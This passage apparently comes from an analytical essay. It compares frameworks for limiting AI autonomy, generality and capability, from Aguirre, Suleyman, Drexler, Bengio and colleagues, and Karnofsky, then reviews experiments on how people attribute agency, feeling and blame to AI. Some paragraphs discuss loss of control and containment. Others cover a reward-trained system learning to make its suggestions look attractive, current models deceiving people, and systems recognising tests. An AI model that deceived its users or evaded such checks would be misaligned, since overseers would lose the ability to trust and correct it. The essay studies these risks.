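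### Aguirre and the overlap of three properties

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, reinterprets the letters of AGI as autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He argues that the danger is greatest when all three are high, and that governments should stop companies from building such systems until the companies can show the systems are safe. He notes that such a system need not be sentient.

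His rules become stricter as the properties accumulate:

| Tier | System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | A safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Guaranteed limits on risk, including an off-switch nobody can remove |
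| 4 | Above a cap on computing power | Prohibited unless countries agree to lift the cap | Prohibited unless countries agree to lift the cap |

A safety case is a developer's documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aguirre would cap computation at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in training, or 10²⁰ per second in use. He would also make companies liable for any harm done by systems strong in all three properties, even if nobody was careless. Companies could avoid this stricter liability by showing that a system is weak, narrow or passive, or that they can guarantee control of it.

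Aguirre's definitions cover Tallinn's loop. A system is strong in autonomy if it can carry out long real-world tasks with little supervision, or if someone can easily make it do so. To count as passive, a system must stay limited even after modest changes. Aguirre lists GPT-4 as a system without strong autonomy, but developers have since built agents from similar models by adding an execution loop. Many of today's chat models probably count as strong in autonomy under his definition, even when they are only answering questions.

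Aguirre names MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to play games, as strong in both generality and intelligence. That puts it in tier 2, with registration and audits. GPT-4 is strong only in generality, so it belongs in tier 1, though few people would think MuZero needs more supervision. The tier depends on how many properties are strong, not on what the system could do with them.

Aguirre makes an exception for especially risky uses. He says an AI system with expert knowledge of viruses should probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive. This exception implies that the overlap doesn't cover every serious danger, because a person can supply the goal and carry out the actions.

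### Tool AI with an autonomous bidding bot

Aguirre recommends building "Tool AI" instead of AGI. He describes it as "a controllable tool for human use" rather than an uncontrollable rival or replacement. His least worrying examples are a bot that bids in auctions (autonomous, but neither general nor very capable), a small language model (general, but weak and passive), and AlphaGo (very capable, but narrow). He also lists "competent but narrow and controllable agents" as Tool AI in a table of terms.

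A bidding bot spends its owner's money without asking about each bid, so it is an agent in Karnofsky's sense. Combining the two meanings of "tool" gives a false conclusion:

1. The bidding bot is a tool, in Aguirre's sense.
2. A tool leaves the acting to a person, in Karnofsky's sense.
3. So the bidding bot leaves the bidding to a person.

The same table gives "weak AI" as a related term for narrow AI, so a reader who knows Searle's definition of "weak" and Karnofsky's definition of "tool" has to relearn both words. Aguirre calls a system a tool when people can control it in proportion to its power. He adds that a tool can still be dangerous, and compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger.

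Aguirre wants guarantees for autonomous tools like those engineers give for aircraft, with an estimated chance of failure and a reason to believe the estimate. The most ambitious guarantee would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the program down. People can now prove simple properties of short programs, and he hopes AI will make such proofs possible for much larger ones. Until then, people who call a powerful autonomous system a tool are partly expressing a hope that it can be controlled.

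Aguirre also raises a difficulty for his own scheme. Pushing one of the three properties very far tends to raise the others, and it may be hard to build an extremely general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. If so, a brilliant oracle would already be close to the forbidden overlap. He suggests training such systems to be poor planners, or to avoid questions about what to do. The second measure would make an oracle much less useful, since many of the questions people would most like to ask it are about what to do.

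Aguirre's three properties roughly match the scales in Google DeepMind's 2023 Levels of AGI framework, with intelligence in place of performance. But that framework lets a system count as AGI without autonomy, whereas Aguirre's table of terms defines full AGI as a system that works autonomously. An oracle that answers questions on every subject better than any expert, but cannot easily be made to act, can therefore count as AGI under the 2023 framework, while Aguirre's rules put it in tier 2. If a treaty banned "AGI" without defining it, its signatories could disagree about whether the oracle was legal.

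### Microsoft's humanist superintelligence

In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence". *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) proposes limiting generality and autonomy while keeping capability very high. The systems should "tend towards the domain specific", and there should be "real restrictions on autonomy". Suleyman's main example is MAI-DxO, which diagnoses the difficult cases that *The New England Journal of Medicine* sets for its readers. He reports that it solved 85% of them, while human doctors solved at most about 20%.

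The essay describes superintelligence in the usual way, as AI that far outperforms people at all tasks. A "domain specific" superintelligence doesn't fit that description and is close to what other writers call superhuman narrow AI. Someone who hears that Microsoft is building superintelligence may expect the broad kind.

Two other texts from the same day emphasise different things. Suleyman's shorter announcement, *MAI's Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision* (2025), defines humanist superintelligence as advanced AI that stays controllable, aligned and in the service of humanity. A broad and highly autonomous agent would meet that definition if it reliably did what people wanted. Albergotti's Semafor article, *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (2025), reported that the company would put human control ahead of maximum capability. Depending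 on which text they read, people could conclude that Microsoft is limiting breadth and autonomy, or capability, or only the chance of disobedience.

Suleyman argues that a series of domain-specific systems poses "less severe" problems of alignment and containment. His argument relies on narrow systems being easier to contain, which is plausible when the system itself is narrow. But MAI-DxO, a medical product, coordinates other AI models. If those models are general, they could do many things outside medicine, and whether they do depends on how well MAI-DxO confines them.

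The premise doesn't apply to another of Suleyman's examples, an AI companion for everyone that would help people learn, act and be productive. A companion that helps with homework, gets errands done and gives emotional support is broad, and at least partly an agent. If it is safe, that will be because its autonomy is restricted or it is well aligned. Suleyman also writes that nobody he has met can say how to guarantee the safety of a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He expects less safe systems to develop faster and operate more freely, and says companies and governments would have to solve that problem together.

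### A superhuman drug designer under each scheme

Suppose a system designs medicines better than any chemist and can do nothing else. One version shows a chemist twenty molecules, with the probability that each will block a protein involved in a disease. The other orders the ingredients, has robots make and test the molecules, and uses the results to choose the next batch.

| Scheme | Version that displays molecules | Version that runs the laboratory |
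|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Tool | Agent |
| Levels of AGI | High performance, narrow, low autonomy | High performance, narrow, higher autonomy |
| Drexler | A service, if its job is bounded | A service, if its job is bounded |
| Bengio and colleagues | Not an agent, if it only estimates probabilities | Narrow agent, possibly safe with limits and a guard |
| Aguirre | Strong in intelligence, tier 1 | Strong in intelligence and autonomy, tier 2 |
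| Suleyman | Fits the description | Fits if people restrict its autonomy enough |

Drexler's scheme treats the two versions alike but requires instructions to limit time and resources. "Keep going until you find a cure" would not qualify. "Run at most 500 tests in thirty days and report the best five" would, and it still lets the robots do the work.

Bengio and colleagues argue that the version that only displays molecules could still have goals, depending on how it was trained. If its makers rewarded it whenever a chemist picked one of its suggestions, it may have learned to make its suggestions look attractive, and a chemist who can't follow its reasoning may not notice. A system like Scientist AI would estimate the chance that each molecule works, whoever picks it. Bengio and colleagues also argue that researchers can use these probabilities to choose informative experiments, so drug discovery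 wouldn't require an agent trained by rewards. Robots could still carry out the experiments.

Under Aguirre's scheme, adding the robots moves the system up a tier, though neither version is near the overlap. This is reasonable if the worry is that people will lose control of the system, but the difference between the versions matters less for poisoning. A system that can predict which molecules block a harmful protein may also be able to predict which ones block a protein that keeps people alive. Someone who asks the passive version for a poison supplies the goal and acts on the answer himself. Bengio and colleagues treat this as misuse, a separate problem from loss of control, and would have the guard refuse to answer. Aguirre's exception for virology could cover it too.

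Suppose the company now replaces the specialised program with a general language model trained on the chemistry literature, and instructs it to discuss only medicines. The product looks the same to the chemist, but the reasons for trusting it as a narrow system no longer apply unless the company can show that the model follows this instruction even when users try to get around it.

### Evidence from one kind of system used for another

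Each proposal gives its own reason for expecting safety, so evidence for one may not support another. Here is a tempting argument for a general AI system that only answers questions:

1. AlphaFold only displays its predictions, and nobody has lost control of it.
2. The proposed general system would also only display its answers.
3. So nobody would lose control of the general system.

AlphaFold is both passive and narrow, so we cannot tell from its record which property has kept it under control. Narrow systems that act, such as driverless cars and trading programs, have caused injuries and large losses, but not because they planned to stop people from correcting them. This suggests that narrowness prevents much of the danger even when a system acts on its own, so AlphaFold's record is weak evidence of how much passivity would reduce the danger from a system with broad knowledge.

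Bengio and colleagues say that a system needs affordances, goals and intelligence together to escape human control. The record of narrow systems supports the part about intelligence, since these systems know too little to plan an escape. It doesn't support the part about goals, because a system that knows too little would be no threat with or without them. Testing that part requires a system with broad knowledge and no goals.

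Chat assistants are a closer comparison, because they are general and mostly leave the acting to people. But their developers trained them on human approval, which on this account gives them goals. A good record for chat assistants therefore isn't evidence that removing goals works, and deception by a chatbot isn't evidence against Scientist AI, which would learn differently. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which current models deceive people, but as evidence against current training methods, which the experiments tested.

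Bengio and his colleagues plan to make a guard in the short term by adjusting an existing language model, and later to train a Scientist AI from the start. They expect much stronger guarantees from the later system because it would never have learned by imitating people or pursuing rewards. If the early guard performs well, they could easily take that as evidence that the later design has no goals, when it would be evidence only about guards.

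Drexler presents translation as an example of a safe service that could become superintelligent. The example supports his claim that a system can know a great deal and keep to its task, but it is not evidence about thousands of services that develop one another. Suleyman's 85% figure measures skill at diagnosis, not how easily the system can be contained.

Aguirre uses narrow systems more carefully. He cites their superhuman results to argue that people can have most of the benefits of AI without AGI, and those results do measure usefulness. He separately asks whether people can manage Tool AI, including general systems, and answers "a clear...maybe". He is optimistic only about systems about as powerful as the best of early 2025, which developers have since surpassed.

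Researchers could also test for these properties more directly. To check whether a general question-answerer has a stake in the outcome, they could ask it for the same forecast twice, saying once that the forecast will be published and once that nobody will act on it. If the question is about an imagined world where its answers have no effect, the two probabilities should match. For a collection of services, they could block one route to a result and see whether the remaining services find another without being told to. For a domain-specific product, they could repeatedly ask for something outside the domain, wording the request differently each time. A clever system might recognise any of these as a test, so a pass would be weaker evidence than a failure.

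## Experiments on whether people infer one property from another

Rehak and the European expert group included mind, breadth and goal pursuit in their definitions, but a definition only shows how its author uses a word. Psychologists have tested how other people think about these properties, mostly by asking them to rate a machine from a short description, changing a word or a sentence in it, and comparing the ratings.

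### Feeling and acting as two parts of a mind

Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, tested whether people place minds on a single scale from less to more. They analysed 2,399 online surveys from 2,040 people. In each survey, the respondent compared thirteen characters, two at a time, on one capacity, such as feeling pain or making plans, or on one personal judgment. The characters included adults, a baby, a dog, a frog, a dead woman, God and Kismet, a robot that responds to people with its gaze, facial expressions, posture and babbling.

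The researchers then looked for capacities whose ratings rose and fell together, and found two groups. One, which they called "experience", covers hunger, fear, pain and other feelings. The other, "agency", covers self-control, morality, memory, planning, communication and thought. God scored high on agency and low on experience, while the baby showed the reverse pattern, according to Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007). The robot scored below adult humans on both. Gray and Wegner later called the difference in agency significant and the "experience gap" striking in *Feeling robots and human zombies* (2012).

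"Agency" in this study covers capacities such as morality and thought, so it differs from being an agent in Karnofsky's sense. A Roomba cleans without supervision, but few people would credit it with either. Breadth wasn't among the capacities, so the study separates two aspects of mind but doesn't address the distinctions between narrow and general AI or between tool and agent AI.

The Harvard Gazette slightly overstates the result by calling the two dimensions independent. The statistical method the researchers chose always produces uncorrelated dimensions, and the first accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings against 8% for the second. For most of the characters, more feeling went with more agency. Consciousness fell almost evenly between the two groups, although the survey had defined it as having experiences and being aware of things.

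Respondents did distinguish agency from experience in moral judgments. When they chose which of two characters deserved more punishment for causing a death, their choices correlated far more strongly with agency (0.82) than with experience (0.22). When they chose which character it would be more painful to harm, the correlation was much higher for experience (0.85) than for agency (0.26). The Ohio bill uses one declaration about sentience to settle both responsibility and rights, which these respondents based on different properties.

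### From acting to feeling, and the reverse

Gray and Wegner tested directly whether people infer agency from experience or experience from agency. They gave each of 45 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, one of three descriptions of an imaginary supercomputer, the Delta-Cray. Participants rated the computer's agency and experience, and their own unease, from 1 to 5.

| Description | Agency | Experience | Unease |
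|---|---|---|---|
| Like a normal computer, but much more powerful | 1.83 | 1.03 | 1.22 |
| Plans ahead and acts independently, with self-control | 3.97 | 1.03 | 1.36 |
| Feels hunger, fear and other emotions | 1.83 | 4.53 | 3.27 |

People did not rate a computer that planned and acted as more likely to feel, or one that felt as more likely to plan. With about fifteen people per description, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The last column shows how "creeped out" people were, not how dangerous they thought the computer was.

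In *The Uncanny of Mind in a Machine*, Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues found a similar order in online experiments with robots. Robots that could feel were the eeriest, followed by robots that could plan and control themselves, and then robots without minds. The researchers called the mindless robots "tools", contrasting a tool with a mind as Searle did.

A much larger study did find that people infer one property from another. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) described an AI as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. They defined autonomy as the capacity to govern oneself and sentience as the capacity to sense and feel. The Sentience Institute, which announced the study as its own, reports 374 participants in three pilots and 2,702 in four main experiments. Pauketat and colleagues report that describing an AI as sentient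 raised its perceived autonomy more than describing it as autonomous raised its perceived sentience.

So people do infer something like goal pursuit when they attribute a mind to an AI. If reading that an AI has feelings makes it seem more self-governing, then persuading people that AI feels nothing may make it seem less so. Brooks and Searle invited their readers to make that inference in 2014. The 2012 experiment may have missed the effect because of its size, or because hunger and fear don't suggest planning. People may also have changed their minds about machines after years of talking to them.

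### The label "artificial intelligence"

A label alone may lead people to infer properties, as a description can. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments on this in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*. In the first, 397 people each saw one of ten terms, such as "algorithm", "computer program", "robot" or "artificial intelligence", with no description of any system, and rated how much they agreed with statements about it.

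"Artificial intelligence" sounded more human than most of the other terms, and less controllable than "computer", "computer program" or "robot". It also scored higher on competence than "algorithm", "automated system" or "decision support system". The competence statements included one that the thing has great potential in what it can be used for, which is partly about breadth, and the human-likeness statements included one that it has intentions. The label therefore raised impressions related to both breadth and goals.

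That doesn't show that people inferred the goals from the breadth, because films and news stories could have taught them each association separately. Participants who were keener on technology credited the systems with more competence but were less likely to see them as human, which is weak evidence against the inference. If people generally inferred intentions from competence, we would expect the two ratings to rise together.

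Langer and colleagues also asked participants whether the system would do better or worse than a human at thirteen tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. The label made no significant difference to these answers. The researchers suspect that the comparison led people to think of every system simply as "not a human".

In the second experiment, 622 people read about an employee who was either assigned maintenance work in a factory or evaluated on his calls in a customer service centre. This was done by either a human manager or a system with one of six labels. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the system ranged from 2.48 to 3.67 depending on its label when it evaluated calls, and more narrowly, from 4.60 to 5.28, when it assigned maintenance. Overall, people trusted an "algorithm", a "robot" or a "sophisticated statistical model" more than "artificial intelligence".

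Every version described the system as deciding "autonomously without human intervention", so the labels changed trust while the stated autonomy stayed the same. Someone might distrust an "artificial intelligence" that grades employees because they have read about biased hiring software, without thinking about its goals. The task mattered more than the label. Langer and colleagues expect label effects to shrink when people have more information about a system, such as its accuracy in testing.

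### "Tool", "teammate" and "employee"

*What's in a Name?* (2026) compares the labels that companies use when they introduce AI to staff. The researchers first surveyed 751 employees who used AI at least once a week. Those who saw their AI as a teammate attributed more agency and conscious experience to it, while seeing it as a tool was more weakly associated with both.

A survey can't show which came first, so the researchers also ran experiments in which students imagined a newcomer joining their team. Among 485 students, calling the AI a "teammate" instead of a "support" raised its rated agency only slightly, from 4.35 to 4.68 on a seven-point scale, just short of statistical significance. Ratings of its conscious experience hardly changed. Another experiment, with 505 other students, used the starker contrast between "teammate" and "tool", and there "teammate" raised both ratings.

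This is the best evidence in this section that the word "tool" affects beliefs about minds. Students who heard an AI called a tool credited it with less feeling than those who heard the same AI called a teammate, although being a tool in Karnofsky's sense implies nothing about feeling. But "teammate" differs from "tool" in more than who does the acting, since teammates are usually people. We can't tell from the experiment whether students first decided that a teammate acts for itself and then concluded that it feels, or drew both conclusions from the word.

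Calling the AI a "teammate" rather than a "tool" affected students' acceptance of it in two opposite ways, which an average could hide. Students who credited the AI with more agency found it more useful, but after the researchers controlled for this, the "teammate" label made the AI seem less useful and harder to work with.

A label can also change what people do. ISPR's *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* (2026) reports an experiment by a researcher named Wiles in which some participants read about an AI tool described as an "employee". They felt less responsible for its output than the other participants did, and were 44% more likely to send its questionable work to a manager for review instead of trusting their own corrections. If that holds up in real offices, the label weakens the safeguard Karnofsky was counting on, a person who checks the output and takes responsibility for it.

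### Who gets the blame

Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, kept the label the same and varied the grammar. Their 122 participants read about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose advice put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, it "tried to provide" good advice and "made an error". In the other, the company had designed it to provide advice, and a dangerous recommendation "was generated". Participants rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients on a scale up to 100.

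The AI's average responsibility rating was about 50 in one version and 49 in the other. The wording affected this rating only among people with little experience of AI, who held the AI more responsible when it was the subject of the verbs. In Petersen and Almor's statistical model, this wording also reduced the company's responsibility, but the company's plain average was slightly higher with it (72 against 69), so that result needs repeating. In both versions Dr. A.I. only gives advice, which makes it a tool in Karnofsky's sense.

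Actual differences in autonomy have a clearer effect. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave about 160 people in Britain and the United States a scenario in which an AI hacks bank accounts after an exchange with a user. They varied who had decided what and asked participants to rate blame from 0 to 100.

| What the AI decides | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
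|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the user orders the hacking | 47 | 87 |
| The means, after the user asks it to make money | 74 | 50 |
| The goal and the means, because it seeks power | 73 | 49 |

Once the AI had chosen to hack the banks, whether it had also chosen the goal made little difference to participants' answers. Under Rehak's definition, a system is a tool unless it sets its own goals, so the AI would be a tool in both of the first two rows, but participants judged those cases differently. They also rated the AI as having more foresight when it had more freedom (69 in the second row, 52 in the first), though the crime was the same. They seem to have inferred something mental from autonomy, though a planning program could predict the results of its actions without having a mind.

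*AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision* reports an experiment with 300 people in which greater AI involvement in a legal decision raised the responsibility that participants gave the AI from 1.99 to 4.76 on a seven-point scale, but raised their trust in it only from 3.15 to 3.73. A label's effect on trust is therefore weak evidence of whom people would blame.

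### How many people think chatbots are conscious

The share of people who appear to believe in conscious AI depends heavily on the survey question. *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (2025) reports a survey of 123 people who rated, from 1 to 5, how likely it was that AI could experience subjective consciousness. Only 11 chose 1, "completely unlikely". The researchers conclude that over 90% thought AI could be conscious in some way, but that figure includes everyone who chose 2. The question was also about what AI could experience, so someone who is sure that today's chatbots feel nothing may still have chosen a number above 1.

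*Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) points out that people can say a chatbot is conscious without believing it, and criticises recent surveys for treating such statements as beliefs. People also credit chatbots with minds indirectly, for example by saying that one "cares", which a survey that asks only about consciousness would miss.

*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports ratings from 2021, before ChatGPT, on a scale from 0 to 100. On average, participants gave AIs 62.7 for thinking analytically and 51.4 for being rational, but only about 34 for having emotions or feelings. Participants thus attributed some ability to AIs without attributing much feeling to them. The averages don't show whether the individuals who rated AIs as most able also rated them as most feeling.

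There is less evidence on the effect of using AI. Of the 123 people in the 2025 survey, 107 had used a chatbot, which leaves only 16 for comparison. Petersen and Almor found that the quarter of their participants with the least AI experience gave Dr. A.I. an average responsibility rating of 60, compared with 34 from the most experienced quarter. Familiarity may make people less inclined to treat AI as a person, but a rating of responsibility isn't a rating of consciousness, and most of these students had very little experience with AI.

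### An experiment that varies breadth

None of these experiments varied how many kinds of task a system can do. Carro and Lagnado say that they kept generality the same in all their scenarios. Pauketat and colleagues come closest to testing whether people infer goals from breadth, since they varied autonomy and sentience separately and list threat among their topics, but that inference is still untested.

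A suitable experiment could describe a hospital's AI system in eight versions:

- It either only schedules operations, or also writes letters, orders supplies and answers legal questions.
- It either shows its proposals to staff or carries them out.
- Its makers say either that it has feelings or that it has none.

Every version would state the same success rate, to keep capability constant. Each participant would read one version and rate how likely the system is to harm a patient and how likely it is that staff could not stop it. In *I, Robot*, Müller, Gao and colleagues (2020) used pictures to study the perceived danger of robots, but written descriptions make it easier to change one property at a time.

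These eight versions would show how much each property adds to judged danger, but not which properties people infer from others, because every version specifies all of them. A second group would therefore read only the sentence about the system's tasks, then rate how dangerous the system is and whether it acts without approval, has aims of its own and feels anything.

Suppose this second group rates the broad system 20 points more dangerous than the narrow one, but people who know that it just shows proposals and has no feelings rate it only 5 points more dangerous. About 15 of the 20 points would then come from readers' assumptions about whether it acts or feels, and researchers could use the readers' other ratings to tell which assumption mattered.

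A reader who assumes that a general system is also an agent is not necessarily confused. Gwern gives reasons to expect owners to turn capable systems into agents, and the reader may have the same tendency in mind. The researchers could ask how many of 100 general systems would act without approval. An answer of 70 suggests a guess about a tendency, while 100 suggests that the reader treats breadth and agency as one property. The researchers could then tell everyone that the system they rated only shows proposals, and see whether the danger ratings fall. People whose ratings stay the same may have another reason, such as fear of bad advice, so the researchers should ask them to explain.

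The last step would be to keep the description fixed and change only the name, from "narrow AI" to "weak AI", "tool AI", "AGI" or "strong AI". If "weak AI" made the system seem safer than "narrow AI" did, the difference could only come from the name.
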